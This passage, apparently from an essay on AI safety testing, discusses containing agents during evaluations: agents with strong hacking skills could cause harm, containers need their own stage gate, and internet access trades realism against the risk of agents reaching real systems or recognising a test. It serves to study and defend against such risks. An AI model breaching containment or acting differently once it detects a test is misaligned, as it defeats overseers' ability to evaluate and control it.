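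These measures are sensible, and testing is probably already harmless for an agent that can only issue refunds in a mock shop. For agents with strong hacking skills, developers should assume that testing could cause harm. The container then needs its own stage gate, which requires evidence that it will hold before the agent is first run. Containment also conflicts with realism, because internet access makes a test more like real use and harder for the agent to recognise as a test, but also lets the agent reach real systems. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against containment.
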